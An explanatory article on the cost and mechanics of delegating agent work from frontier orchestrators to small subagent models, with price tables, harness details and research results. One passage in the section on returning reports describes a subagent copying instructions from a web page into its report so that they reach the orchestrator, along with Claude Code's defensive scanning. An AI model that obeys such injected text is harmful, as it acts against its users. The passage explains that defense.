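# Small language models as subagents, and when they are worth their cost

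## Agents, subagents and small models

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading the results until it has finished a task. The tools might search a folder, run a program or look something up on the web. In larger agent systems, one model, the orchestrator (some papers say "lead"), hands parts of the task to other model runs, called subagents (or "workers"). A strong, expensive model can lead while smaller, faster and cheaper ones do some of the work, and the companies that sell these models promote this arrangement. When Anthropic released its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, it suggested in *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* that the larger Sonnet 4.5 could plan a complex job and then direct several runs of Haiku 4.5 working on the parts in parallel.

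### One bug, with and without subagents

Suppose an online shop charges sales tax twice on discounted orders, and a developer asks an agent to fix the fault in a repository of several thousand files. The harness, an ordinary program between the developer and the model, sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model returns a tool call, such as a search for the word "tax". The harness runs the search, adds the results to the text so far and sends the whole text back to the model, which returns another call, perhaps to open a file, change a line or run the tests. The harness repeats this loop until the tests pass and the model writes a closing message instead of a tool call.

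The model keeps no memory between those steps, so the harness has to supply its context (all the text it reads before producing the next step) again each time. Companies measure this text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In a job like this, a dozen opened files and a few test logs can easily come to 60,000 tokens. Most of that text may have nothing to do with the bug, but the model rereads it at every later step.

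Given the same job, an orchestrator with subagents delegates the search. It writes a brief, the instructions for a subagent, asking it to find every place in the repository that calculates sales tax, list the file and line of each, and change nothing. The harness starts a second model run with that brief and a fresh context, so the subagent doesn't see the developer's conversation or anything else the orchestrator has read. The subagent searches, opens its dozen files and returns a report of perhaps 300 words, which is usually the only part of its work that the orchestrator reads. The orchestrator learns from the report that two functions both add tax, works out which one is at fault and fixes it. It may leave the test run to another subagent.

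The subagent reads the 60,000 tokens instead of the orchestrator, which costs little if the subagent runs on a cheap model. But the orchestrator now depends on the subagent's report. If the subagent had missed a third function that adds tax, nothing in the orchestrator's context would reveal the omission.

A bug like this needs one or two subagents. At the other extreme, Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, its most capable generally available model, reports that the model could coordinate hundreds of subagents in testing, or even more than a thousand.

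### What "small" means

People use "small model" in two senses. The first is commercial and means the cheapest and fastest tier in a provider's range, such as Anthropic's Haiku or OpenAI's Luna. Customers use these models over the internet and usually don't know how large they are. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists the model's release date, its prices and the length of text it accepts (up to a million tokens), but not its size. Price is also a poor guide to size. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, presumably without making the model smaller.

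The second sense is technical and refers to the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model that training sets. In *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, Sharma and Mehta (2025) define small models as those with 1 to 12 billion parameters, occasionally about 20 billion, and argue that such models should do most agent work by default. A looser convention goes up to about 30 billion, which is roughly what one data-center GPU can hold. At two bytes per parameter, 30 billion parameters take up 60 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100 has 80. Most of these models are open, meaning anyone can download the parameters, run the model on their own hardware and train it further.

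The one-GPU test and the parameter count can give different results. According to OpenAI's *Models*, the open model gpt-oss-120b fits on a single H100 despite its roughly 120 billion parameters, because OpenAI stores most of them in a compressed form. The same catalog lists the 20-billion-parameter version as "medium-sized", while Sharma and Mehta would put it at the top end of small.

Both kinds are cheap and fast compared with a frontier model, one of the strongest and most expensive models available at the time. Haiku and Luna users pay only for the tokens they use, while someone who runs an open model pays for the GPU even when it is idle, but can adapt the model to a single job. A finding about one kind may not apply to the other.

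### How providers charge

Providers set separate prices per million tokens for input (what the model reads) and output (what it writes). They charge a third, lower rate for cached input, which is input that repeats the start of an earlier request to the same model. Providers offer this discount, called prompt caching, because an agent sends nearly the same text at every step. Under OpenAI's rate card for business customers, the bill is the sum of the three token counts, in millions, each multiplied by its own rate.

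A request in which a model reads 60,000 new tokens of code and writes 2,000 tokens in reply costs $0.007 on Claude Haiku 5.5 and $0.56 on Claude Fable 5.2, which is 80 times as much. Haiku costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, so the input costs $0.006 and the output $0.001. Fable costs $8 and $40 per million, so the input costs $0.48 and the output $0.08.

Current models write out intermediate reasoning before they reply, and providers bill this reasoning as output. Most models have an effort setting that controls how much reasoning they produce. A higher setting doesn't change the price per token, but it can multiply the number of tokens.

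The table below gives standard rates in US dollars per million tokens as of late November 2026. The Claude rows come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform*. The rates for the two GPT-6.2 models come from OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, and those for Terra and Luna come from an edition of that list published before the GPT-6.2 release. The descriptions of the OpenAI models condense the wording of OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, and its November announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

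| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | What the provider recommends it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | Real-time products; subagents inside larger systems |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, longer prompts | $0.50 | $0.05 | $2.50 | Same |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | Everyday coding; customer-facing agents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | Long coding jobs; multi-step agents in companies |
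| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | Projects that run for days; frontier research |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | Focused, high-volume tasks |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 | $0.05 | $5 | Work with images and screens; clear writing |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | Everyday work |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | The hardest projects |

The two companies' input and output prices match for their cheapest models, their most expensive models and those at the $2 level in between. The most expensive models cost 80 times as much as the cheapest, but most people face a smaller price gap. Anthropic advises starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work, and Haiku costs one-fortieth as much as Opus and one-twentieth as much as Sonnet.

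Haiku's price increase at 100,000 tokens matters particularly for agents because their contexts grow as they work. A prompt just over that threshold costs five times as much per token as one just under it. Luna's increase is smaller and comes later. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) put it at 272,000 tokens, where the rates rise to $0.20 and $0.75, and concluded that Luna looks like a much better deal for long prompts. A subagent that starts with a fresh context and a narrow task has a good chance of staying below both thresholds, but one that has to read half a repository may not.

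### How fast the cheap tier has changed

Until 2026, Anthropic's small models became more expensive with each generation. The original Claude 3 Haiku cost $0.25 for input and $1.25 for output, Haiku 3.5 cost $0.80 and $4, and Haiku 4.5 cost $1 and $5 in October 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*). Haiku 5.5 reversed the trend on October 7, 2026, with prices of $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts under 100,000 tokens. That is a tenth of Haiku 4.5's price and less than half of the original Haiku's.

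The actual price cut is a little smaller than the price list suggests, because Haiku 5.5 splits the same text into about 30% more tokens, according to Anthropic's documentation (Willison measured about 25% on one long prompt). For a fixed amount of text, the price fell by a factor of nearly eight. For prompts over 100,000 tokens, it fell by only half per token and by rather less than half per page.

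OpenAI cut prices first and faster. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) dates the release of GPT-5.6 Luna to July 9, 2026 and its 80% price cut to July 30. According to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on the company's developer forum, the price fell from $1 to $0.20 for input and from $6 to $1.20 for output. GPT-6 Luna followed on September 22 at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reported OpenAI's explanation that it had found cheaper ways to run the models and cache their input. Within eleven weeks of GPT-5.6 Luna's launch, the price of OpenAI's cheapest current tier had fallen by 90% for input and 92% for output.

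Frontier model prices fell much less. Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40, a fifth less than Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50. Willison (2026) points out in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that Astra's price also fell by a fifth in November. The price gap between small and frontier models has therefore widened. In October 2025, Haiku 4.5 cost a third as much as Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic then called its frontier model. A year later, Haiku 5.5 costs an eightieth as much as Fable 5.2.

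That affects how to read almost any older figure on delegation. A small model at a third of the large model's price saved nothing if it needed three times as many tokens to do the same job. At an eightieth of the price, it would have to use eighty times as many tokens before the saving disappeared. Delegation can still lose money, mostly through the expensive tokens the orchestrator uses to write briefs, read reports and repair bad work.

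### What providers recommend small models for

Anthropic's advice is more specific. Its product page, *Claude Haiku 5.5*, recommends the model for sorting, summarizing and routing large volumes of text (routing means deciding which model or department should handle a request), and for compaction, which shortens an agent's context when it grows too long. It also recommends Haiku for form filling, data entry and simple coding, meaning direct edits and small, specific changes across many files. As a subagent, Haiku is for "coding and well-defined tasks", while Fable or Opus plans the work and delegates it. Anthropic recommends Opus for complex coding and Sonnet for "well-scoped tasks", which leaves some overlap, and doesn't explain how a developer or an orchestrator should tell a well-scoped task from a well-defined one.

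OpenAI says less about using Luna, its cheapest model, as a subagent. Its developer guide recommends Luna for "focused, high-volume tasks" and does not single it out for subagent work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* compared the previous Luna to the "nano" tier of earlier model families. In March 2026, when OpenAI sold both a nano and a slightly larger mini model, it recommended the mini for subagents and the nano for simple high-volume work. By July, the company had become more ambitious for its cheaper models. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* listed large-scale document analysis and routine implementation (ordinary programming) among the jobs that had become cheap enough to run widely.

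OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to divide work among parallel subagents, but warns in the guide that the model may delegate less often than a developer wants. To encourage more delegation, OpenAI suggests a prompt with an instruction to delegate where this "could save time or improve quality". The suggested wording does not mention cost.

These are product descriptions from companies that sell both small and large models. They are a reasonable guide to where a small model might do well, but they don't measure how much combining the two saves. Token prices alone don't show this either, because the cost of a job also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Willison asks each new model to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. At its lowest effort setting, Haiku 5.5 did this in 7 seconds for about 0.09 cents. At its highest, it took more than five minutes, wrote 67,647 tokens and cost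 3.4 cents. GPT-6.2 Sol, whose tokens cost 20 times as much, produced its drawing at the "high" setting for 2.4 cents.

The pelican is only one example, but the same thing can happen in serious work. OpenAI reports that in several evaluations GPT-6 Astra cost less per task than earlier models with lower token prices, because it needed far fewer tokens. A cheap subagent may likewise take many more steps than a strong one, or return a report so poor that the orchestrator has to redo the work at eighty times the price. It may also do the job well for a fraction of a cent. When does handing work to such a model lower the cost of a finished task without lowering its quality?

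## How a subtask is handed over and reported back

Whether a small subagent is worth using depends partly on what information is lost between the two models. Whatever the orchestrator leaves out of its brief, or the subagent leaves out of its report, usually doesn't reach the other model. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* documents each step of this exchange for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, as of late November 2026.

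### Deciding to delegate

In Claude Code, the orchestrator reads the developer's request and picks a subagent from a list that gives each one's name and a short description of its job. Claude Code comes with three main subagents: Explore searches code without changing it, Plan gathers background for a proposal, and a general-purpose subagent can read and edit. Developers can add others by writing a text file with a description, instructions, a list of permitted tools and a model. In the sales tax example, finding every tax calculation in the repository is a job for Explore.

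Search is an obvious subtask to hand over. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 benchmark tasks in coding, terminal use and document retrieval. The agents spent about 43% of their steps and 28% of the cost on searching for files. They later referred to only 27% of the text that their tools had returned. Most of what a search returns could therefore stay in a subagent's context without loss, provided the subagent can tell which part matters.

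Anthropic advises keeping a task in the main conversation rather than giving it to a subagent if it needs frequent back-and-forth, if its phases share a lot of context, or if it is a quick edit. A new subagent may also need time to gather context, which matters when someone is waiting.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, leaves more of the decision to delegate to the user. According to OpenAI's September 2026 documentation, Codex starts subagents when the user asks for them or a project's instruction files call for them. ChatGPT Work, a related product, delegates unprompted only at its highest setting, Ultra. OpenAI warns that subagents use more tokens than a single agent doing similar work.

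Some models delegate far more than others in the same harness. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gave frontier models 160 bookkeeping tasks and let them start subagents to read files in parallel. Claude Fable 5 started an average of 4.9 subagents per task and used at least one in 89% of its runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 averaged between 0.2 and 0.4 subagents per task and delegated in 12% to 13% of runs.

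Models that delegated more often didn't benefit more. Benchek and colleagues also ran eight models in a plain harness without subagents and compared the scores. Fable 5 scored 0.8 points lower with subagents available, and GLM-5.2, which delegated nearly as often, changed by less than a point. Grok 4.5 delegated in 69% of its runs and gained 7.5 points, the only statistically significant change. Even that gain may have another cause, because the two harnesses differed in other ways (one blocked repeated tool calls, for example). Subagents reading more documents would also have had little to fix, because in a sample of 74 failures by the three best models, the models had mostly found the right documents and then reasoned badly from them.

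### Choosing the model

Claude Code looks for the subagent's model in four places, in this order: the orchestrator's request to start the subagent, the subagent's definition file, a setting on the developer's machine, and the model that runs the main conversation. If nobody specifies a model, a subagent usually runs on the same one as the orchestrator, so delegation doesn't lower the price per token.

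In October 2025, Catherine Wu, Anthropic's product manager for Claude Code, announced that the tool's Explore subagent ran on Haiku 4.5, in a statement that Willison quoted on his blog. Explore now runs on the same model as the conversation that starts it. When that model is Fable, Explore switches to Opus for customers with a Claude subscription or an Anthropic Console account, but stays on Fable on Amazon Bedrock and several other platforms. Opus and Fable both cost far more than Haiku.

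Anthropic's documentation does not explain the change. It seems to weaken the case for small subagents, because a read-only search looks like the well-defined work for which the company recommends Haiku. Perhaps too many searches missed something, or perhaps Anthropic wanted to be cautious with a default that affects every user. A developer who prefers the old arrangement can define a custom subagent named Explore and assign it to Haiku. Of the subagents that come with Claude Code, only the one that answers questions about Claude Code itself still uses Haiku by default.

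Inheritance can also put a small model on work nobody meant to give it. Claude Code lets subagents start their own subagents, up to three layers deep, and each layer inherits its model from the one above unless someone specifies a different one. If an Opus conversation starts a code reviewer on Haiku, and the reviewer starts a helper to investigate a difficult finding, the helper also runs on Haiku by default.

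Codex subagents also inherit the orchestrator's model by default. If a subagent's definition file names a model, Codex uses it even when the orchestrator requests a different one at launch, whereas Claude Code follows the orchestrator's request. A Codex developer can therefore keep one job on a cheap model by naming that model in the file. Claude Code has a setting that stops the orchestrator from choosing models, but it puts nearly every subagent on the same one. OpenAI suggests GPT-5.6 Terra for exploring code and reviewing large files, and GPT-5.6 Luna for quick, clearly defined jobs that are repetitive or high-volume.

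The developer can also let the orchestrator choose the model. In July 2026, Willison (2026) passed on a tip from Jesse Vincent for saving expensive Fable tokens before a price rise. He told Fable in Claude Code to use its own judgment in picking a suitable "lower power model" for every coding task and run it in a subagent. Claude saved the instruction in the project's memory, so he wouldn't have to repeat it.

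An orchestrator can misjudge which model is best for a subtask. *Cost-Aware Model Orchestration for LLM-based Systems* (Smirnova, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, as an orchestrator that had to choose among 26 image models from their written descriptions. When the descriptions included each model's number of likes on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, GPT-4o-mini mostly chose the most popular one. For image captions, it always chose the same model, although another was more accurate (0.315 against 0.284 on the captioning metric) and used slightly less energy. For questions about images, a model it never chose would have raised accuracy from 0.414 to 0.531 for about 6% more energy.

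Removing the likes didn't help much. The orchestrator then relied on what it had learned about the models in training, and chose one object detector in more than 99% of cases because it rated that detector as stronger. Smirnova and colleagues replaced the orchestrator's choice with a short program that used each model's measured accuracy and energy use to pick the most accurate one within an energy budget. Accuracy rose by between 0.9 and 11.9 percentage points, depending on the task, and choosing a model took 7 milliseconds instead of 4.5 seconds. The program's measurements came from the same datasets as the test, which gave it an advantage.

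A frontier model choosing between Haiku, Sonnet and Opus has an easier choice than GPT-4o-mini had, because price is a rough guide to their strength. But it also relies on descriptions and on training data that may predate the newest small models. A table of measured results on the developer's own tasks would probably help it choose better than a description such as "fast and efficient".

The orchestrator in *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) can learn from earlier runs and does none of the work itself. For each subtask, it fills in four fields (instruction, context, tools and model), starts a subagent with them and reads the result. It can choose a different model for each subtask, whereas a router picks one for the whole task. On GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions that require web searches and file handling, it answered 72.12% correctly at an average cost of $0.70 per task.

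Ruan and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 study the records, results and costs of past runs and rewrite the orchestrator's instructions. After five rounds of six runs each, accuracy reached 75.15% and the cost fell to $0.57. The accuracy gain is five more questions out of 165, which could be luck, so the 18.5% saving is the more interesting result. Even so, the learned policy didn't clearly beat using one model for every subtask. The same orchestrator scored 80.00% at $0.79 with Gemini 3 Flash alone, and 67.87% at $0.14 with DeepSeek-V3.2 alone.

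### Writing the brief

A new subagent in Claude Code starts with its own standing instructions, the brief, the project's instruction files (where developers record rules such as how to run the tests) and a snapshot of the repository's state. It doesn't get the conversation so far or the notes that Claude keeps between sessions. Anthropic also leaves out the instruction files and the snapshot for the Explore subagent, to keep it fast and cheap.

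Suppose the online shop's developer said earlier in the conversation that the team is about to delete the old checkout folder. If the orchestrator doesn't repeat this in the brief, the subagent will search that folder too, and may report its tax function as a likely cause. Anthropic gives a similar example, a rule to ignore a directory, and advises developers to restate any such rule when they ask Claude to delegate. The subagent can't ask the developer about the folder, because Claude Code doesn't give ordinary subagents the tool for asking the user questions.

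Some systems pass on less than Claude Code does, and others pass on everything. OpenRouter, which sells access to many providers' models, has a beta tool that lets one model hand a job to a cheaper one in the middle of a reply. According to OpenRouter, the cheaper model receives only the task description. Codex may pass its subagents the whole conversation by default. A user complained on OpenAI's developer forum in August 2026, in *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, that it does this and that no setting changes it.

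Claude Code can also copy the whole conversation into a type of subagent called a fork. A fork always runs on the same model as the conversation it copies, so a large model can't use one to hand work to a small model. But a fork can reuse the conversation's cached text, which Anthropic says makes it cheaper than a fresh subagent when the task needs the same background.

Giving subagents more context doesn't always improve their work. Ruan and colleagues tested their system on 50 GAIA questions, changing only the context that subagents received. The system scored 86% with the instruction alone, 84% with the orchestrator's full history, and 96% when the orchestrator selected context for each subtask. The first and last averages seem slightly too high, since the paper's breakdown by difficulty adds up to 42, 42 and 46 correct answers, or 84%, 84% and 92%. By those counts, selecting context still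 worked best, but by only four questions.

Training can help a model write better briefs. When Ruan and colleagues put a small open model, Qwen3-8B, in charge of Gemini 3 Flash subagents, the system scored 56.97% on GAIA. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 records of Gemini 3 Flash doing the orchestrator's job, and the score rose to 68.48%. The cost per task rose from $0.36 to $0.68, as the trained model made 56% more attempts.

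### Conversation or short, separate jobs

One alternative to a brief, which is bound to leave something out, is to let the two models talk back and forth. *Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) tried this with a small model on the user's own computer and GPT-4o in the cloud. Together they answered questions about long financial reports, medical records and scientific papers. Only the small model read the document. GPT-4o was given the question and had to get the information it needed by chatting with the small model.

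With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the user's computer, the conversation cut the cloud bill by a factor of 30.4 but kept only 87% of the accuracy GPT-4o achieved when it read everything itself. Narayan and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to ask the Llama model for several things at once, about the whole document. They tested these two difficulties separately on a 3-billion-parameter Llama. Splitting a multi-part instruction into separate requests improved its performance by 56 points. Lengthening the text from under 1,000 tokens to over 65,000 lowered its performance by 13%, even on a simple extraction task.

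Their second system, which gave the paper its name, replaces the conversation with many small jobs. One sample question asks for a chipmaker's depreciation and amortization in 2015 as a percentage of revenue:

1. GPT-4o, which still hasn't seen the company's annual report, writes a short program that cuts it into chunks and pairs each chunk with a one-step instruction. One such instruction is to extract the total revenue for 2015, or to abstain if the chunk doesn't contain it. Fewer than fifteen lines of code can produce hundreds of these jobs.
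2. The small model works through the jobs in parallel. For each one it either abstains or returns an answer with an explanation and a citation, and the program throws away the abstentions.
3. GPT-4o reads the remaining answers and either replies to the user or writes another round of jobs, perhaps to look more closely at one chunk.

With the 8-billion-parameter model, this kept 97.9% of GPT-4o's accuracy and cut the cloud bill by a factor of 5.7. The table shows average accuracy and cloud cost per question for three small models. GPT-4o alone scored 72.4% at $0.233 per question.

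| Small model | Working alone | In conversation with GPT-4o | Doing short jobs for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 44.4% | 63.0%, $0.008 | 70.9%, $0.042 |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 21.3% | 51.8%, $0.010 | 66.2%, $0.052 |
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 14.0% | 23.6%, $0.028 | 67.6%, $0.039 |

The Qwen model gained the most. It was nearly useless alone and not much better in conversation, but it did slightly better on short jobs than the Llama model of the same size. A weak model can apparently be a good subagent if the orchestrator gives it one task at a time.

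These results come from models released in 2024. Today's small models handle long texts and complicated instructions much better, so the gap between the two methods is probably smaller now. The savings leave out the cost of running the small model, which Narayan and colleagues treated as free. Splitting a document can also lose information, because a job given only one chunk can't use a definition from three pages earlier.

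### Returning and using the report

When a Claude Code subagent reports back, the files it opened, the searches that found nothing and its reasoning stay in a separate transcript. Claude Code marks the report as partial if the subagent reaches a step limit, and notifies the orchestrator if a technical error cuts the work short. But it has no such mark for a subagent that stopped looking too early and missed the third tax function.

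A fixed format makes some failures easier to spot. In AOrchestra, a report typically contains a summary of the result, the relevant files or references, and any error messages. In June 2026, Codex had an experimental feature, described in OpenAI's *Subagents*, that started one subagent for each row of a spreadsheet. Each subagent had to submit its result exactly once, in a set format if one was required, and Codex marked the row as an error if nothing arrived. This check doesn't catch wrong results. The citations in Minions are more useful for that because they give the orchestrator a specific passage to check.

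A subagent may also read a web page containing instructions aimed at the orchestrator and copy them into its report. Claude Code scans each report for text that imitates its own system messages, alters any it finds so that the orchestrator reads it as ordinary text, and may add a warning. It also labels the report as a subagent's words, which carry no authority from the user. Anthropic notes that the scan doesn't judge whether the content is malicious.

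If the report leaves a question open, the orchestrator can usually send the subagent a follow-up message, and the subagent continues with everything it has read still in its context. The orchestrator can't do this with Explore and Plan. If it's unclear from Explore's report whether it searched the invoicing code, the orchestrator has to search that code itself or start a new subagent, which won't have the first search in its context.

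The orchestrator then has to fit the report into its own work. Long reports from many subagents can fill its context with the detail that delegation was supposed to keep out, and OpenRouter's instructions for its tool recommend capping how much the cheaper model may write. Combining several results can also make the answer worse. In the image experiments by Smirnova and colleagues, the orchestrator ran an unnecessary second model alongside the detector for 99.2% of object detection requests. Accuracy on those requests was 20.1%, compared with 68.2% when it ran only the detector. The researchers suspect that the orchestrator lost information while merging the two outputs into one reply. However, it used the detector alone for only about 35 of the 5,000 images, and those may have been easier.

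## How delegation changes the cost of a task

Most of an agent's bill is for rereading its context. Delegation changes both how much text the models read and the price of reading it. A formula gives the savings from each change.

### What one agent costs

Suppose an agent starts with a context of S tokens, made up of instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request. Each step then adds *a* tokens, counting both the tool call that the model writes and the result that the harness appends. The model reads S tokens at the first step, S + *a* at the second, S + 2*a* at the third, and so on. Over *n* steps, this adds up to:

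total input = *n*S + *a* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so a job with twice as many steps can take nearly four times as much reading.

Prompt caching makes most of that reading cheap. Each piece of text is new only once, so if the cache works perfectly, the model reads S + *a*(*n* − 1) tokens at the full input price and the rest at the cached price. The cost of the job is then:

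cost = new input × input price + repeated input × cached price + output × output price

Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million tokens for new input, $0.10 for cached input and $10 for output. An agent running on it that starts with 20,000 tokens of context and adds 2,000 per step, including 300 it writes itself, reads 11.9 million tokens over 100 steps, of which only 218,000 are new. The total cost is about $1.90, made up of $0.44 for new input, $1.17 for cached input and $0.30 for output. Without caching, the same job would cost about $24. With caching, 200 steps would cost $5.77, three times as much as 100 steps.

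These round numbers are within the range of real use. Park and colleagues analyzed two public collections of people's Claude Code and Codex sessions. Sessions averaged 84 steps and 99,000 tokens in one collection, and 87 steps and 140,000 tokens in the other. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions took up 12,800 tokens before the user typed anything.

The formula leaves out the surcharge for storing new text in the cache. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, new text costs 1.25 times the input price when the harness caches it for five minutes, and twice the input price when it caches it for an hour. The five-minute surcharge would raise the $1.90 to $2.01. The figures below ignore it because it barely changes the comparisons.

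Measurements of real agents also show that rereading accounts for most of the cost in long sessions. Park and colleagues studied two sets of traces. From short sessions to long ones, cached reading rose from 13% to 53% of the cost in one set and from 30% to 73% in the other. The number of steps mattered as much as the amount of text. Among sessions with similar token counts, those with more tool calls cost 1.6 to 26 times as much as those with fewer.

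In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models from 2025 four times on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as an ordinary multi-turn chat about code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers examined most closely, reading cached input was the largest cost in every phase.

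### Shorter contexts and lower prices

Suppose the agent in the example delegates part of the job to five subagents. It takes 30 steps and each subagent takes 14, so the total is still 100. Each subagent starts with 10,000 tokens. The table compares the token counts and costs.

| | One agent, 100 steps | Orchestrator, 30 steps | Five subagents, 14 steps each |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 218,000 | 78,000 | 180,000 |
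| Repeated input | 11,682,000 | 1,392,000 | 1,430,000 |
| Output | 30,000 | 9,000 | 21,000 |
| Cost on Sonnet 5.5 | $1.90 | $0.39 | $0.71 |
| Cost on Haiku 5.5 | – | – | $0.04 |

The delegated job costs $1.10 if every agent runs on Sonnet and $0.43 if the subagents run on Haiku. Splitting one long context into six short ones saves $0.81 by cutting the total reading from 11.9 million tokens to 3.1 million, and Haiku's lower price saves another $0.67. More than half of the saving therefore doesn't depend on using small models.

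The example generously assumes that the orchestrator can delegate 70 of its 100 steps. In the Sonnet 4.5 runs that Bai and colleagues studied, searching and reading code took 30% of the steps. If the orchestrator delegates only those 30 steps, split evenly between two Haiku subagents, the job costs $1.15. That is still 40% less than the single agent costs, because the orchestrator's remaining 70 steps also get cheaper.

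Real work also divides less neatly. Park and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna label which earlier steps each step in their benchmark runs depended on. They calculated that including only the needed history at each step would have lowered the cost by 2% for the shortest runs and 30% for the longest. They treat such figures as upper limits, since they knew in hindsight which text would matter. The calculation also left out the cost of the briefs and reports that real subagents need.

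A developer can get some of this saving without subagents. Park and colleagues built software that trims tool results, removes old text, replaces finished subtasks with summaries, and helps agents find files in fewer steps. It lowered costs by 23% on average, while accuracy fell to 97% of its earlier level. Delegation saves less in a harness that already does this.

How much each of the two savings contributes depends on the orchestrator. With Claude Fable 5.2 in place of Sonnet, the task costs $5.28 with a single agent, $3.83 with Fable subagents and $1.31 with Haiku subagents. Shorter contexts save $1.45 and the lower price saves $2.52, so most of the saving now comes from using the small model. Fable's new input and output cost four times as much as Sonnet's, but its cached input costs only twice as much, so rereading makes up a smaller share of the total cost.

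This also means the 80-fold price gap between Fable and Haiku overstates the difference for agents. Most of what an agent reads is cached input, for which Fable costs only 20 times as much ($0.20 against $0.01). For Sonnet, the gap falls from 20 times to 10.

At these prices, the orchestrator's output can cost more than the subagent's work. A 300-token brief written by Fable costs $0.012, while a Haiku subagent's entire 14-step run costs $0.009. Each report also stays in the orchestrator's context, and the orchestrator processes it again at every later step.

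Subagents that run on the developer's own hardware may add nothing to the token bill. *Delegent* (2026), a harness for coding tasks derived from Claude Code, sends the main loop's calls to a frontier model and the subagents' calls to a small local one. In the example, running the subagents locally would save only another $0.04, because switching to Haiku has already reduced their share to that amount. The orchestrator accounts for the other $0.39.

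### Moving a conversation to a cheaper model

A developer might instead keep everything in one conversation and switch to a cheaper model for the easy steps. This may save little, because each model has its own cache. The new model has to read the entire conversation at the full input price, even if the old model has already cached it.

Take a conversation of 100,000 tokens on Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet can reread it from its cache for $0.01. Haiku 4.5, at $1 per million tokens, would need $0.10 to read it for the first time. Each later reading from Haiku 4.5's own cache would again cost $0.01, the same as on Sonnet, so the switch could only pay off through cheaper new input and output. At the rates in the example, that would take about 26 steps. (Haiku 4.5 splits text into fewer tokens, which would shorten this somewhat.)

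Haiku 5.5 has largely removed this obstacle. Reading the same 100,000 tokens for the first time with Haiku costs $0.01, the same as reading them from cache with Sonnet. One more token would put the prompt over Haiku's threshold and raise the cost to $0.05, but the savings from using Haiku would cover the difference in about four steps.

Switching between the larger models also adds a cost. If a 100,000-token conversation moves from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5, Opus must read it for the first time, which costs $0.40, whereas Fable could read it from cache for $0.02. Later cached readings are no cheaper on Opus, since both models charge $0.20 per million cached tokens.

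Studies of systems that choose a model at each step don't always count the cost of losing the cache when the model changes. *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026) includes it by billing the entire history at the standard input price after each switch. *TurnCost* (2026) names three other systems whose cost calculations ignore the cache: AgentRouter, SWE-Router and MTRouter. Savings reported for such systems may shrink or disappear on a real bill, especially in long conversations.

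A subagent largely avoids the problem, because its fresh context is short and the orchestrator's cache stays intact. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) therefore advises against switching models during a session and suggests using a subagent for work that needs a cheaper model. Martin's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (2026) adds that the best time to switch is when the harness is about to shorten the conversation, since shortening it breaks much of the cache anyway.

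A fork reuses the orchestrator's cached conversation, so its first step is cheap, but it rereads that conversation at every step. If the Sonnet orchestrator forks at 50,000 tokens and the fork takes 14 steps, the fork costs about $0.18, compared with $0.14 for a fresh Sonnet subagent. The costs would be about equal if the fresh subagent needed three or four extra steps to gather background that the fork already had. A fresh Haiku subagent would still cost about a cent.

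### Extra steps and reasoning

The example assumes that Haiku needs as many steps as Sonnet, but weaker models often take more. On the SWE-bench tasks run by Park and colleagues, models averaged from 8 to 63 steps. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 generally took fewer steps than GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that fits on one GPU.

The amount a subagent reads grows with the square of the number of steps, so a model at a twentieth of the price can't take twenty times as many steps for the same money. In the example, a Haiku subagent with the same starting context would match the cost of a 14-step Sonnet subagent at about 60 steps, or about 100 if Haiku didn't have higher prices for long prompts. Even at 28 steps, twice as many as the Sonnet subagent takes, the Haiku subagent would cost only about two cents.

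Reasoning is harder to allow for because the amount varies so much between models. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared every pair of eight models on each of nine sets of questions, covering mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. In 55 of the 252 comparisons (22%), the model with the lower token price cost more. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a higher rate, about one in three of 336 comparisons.

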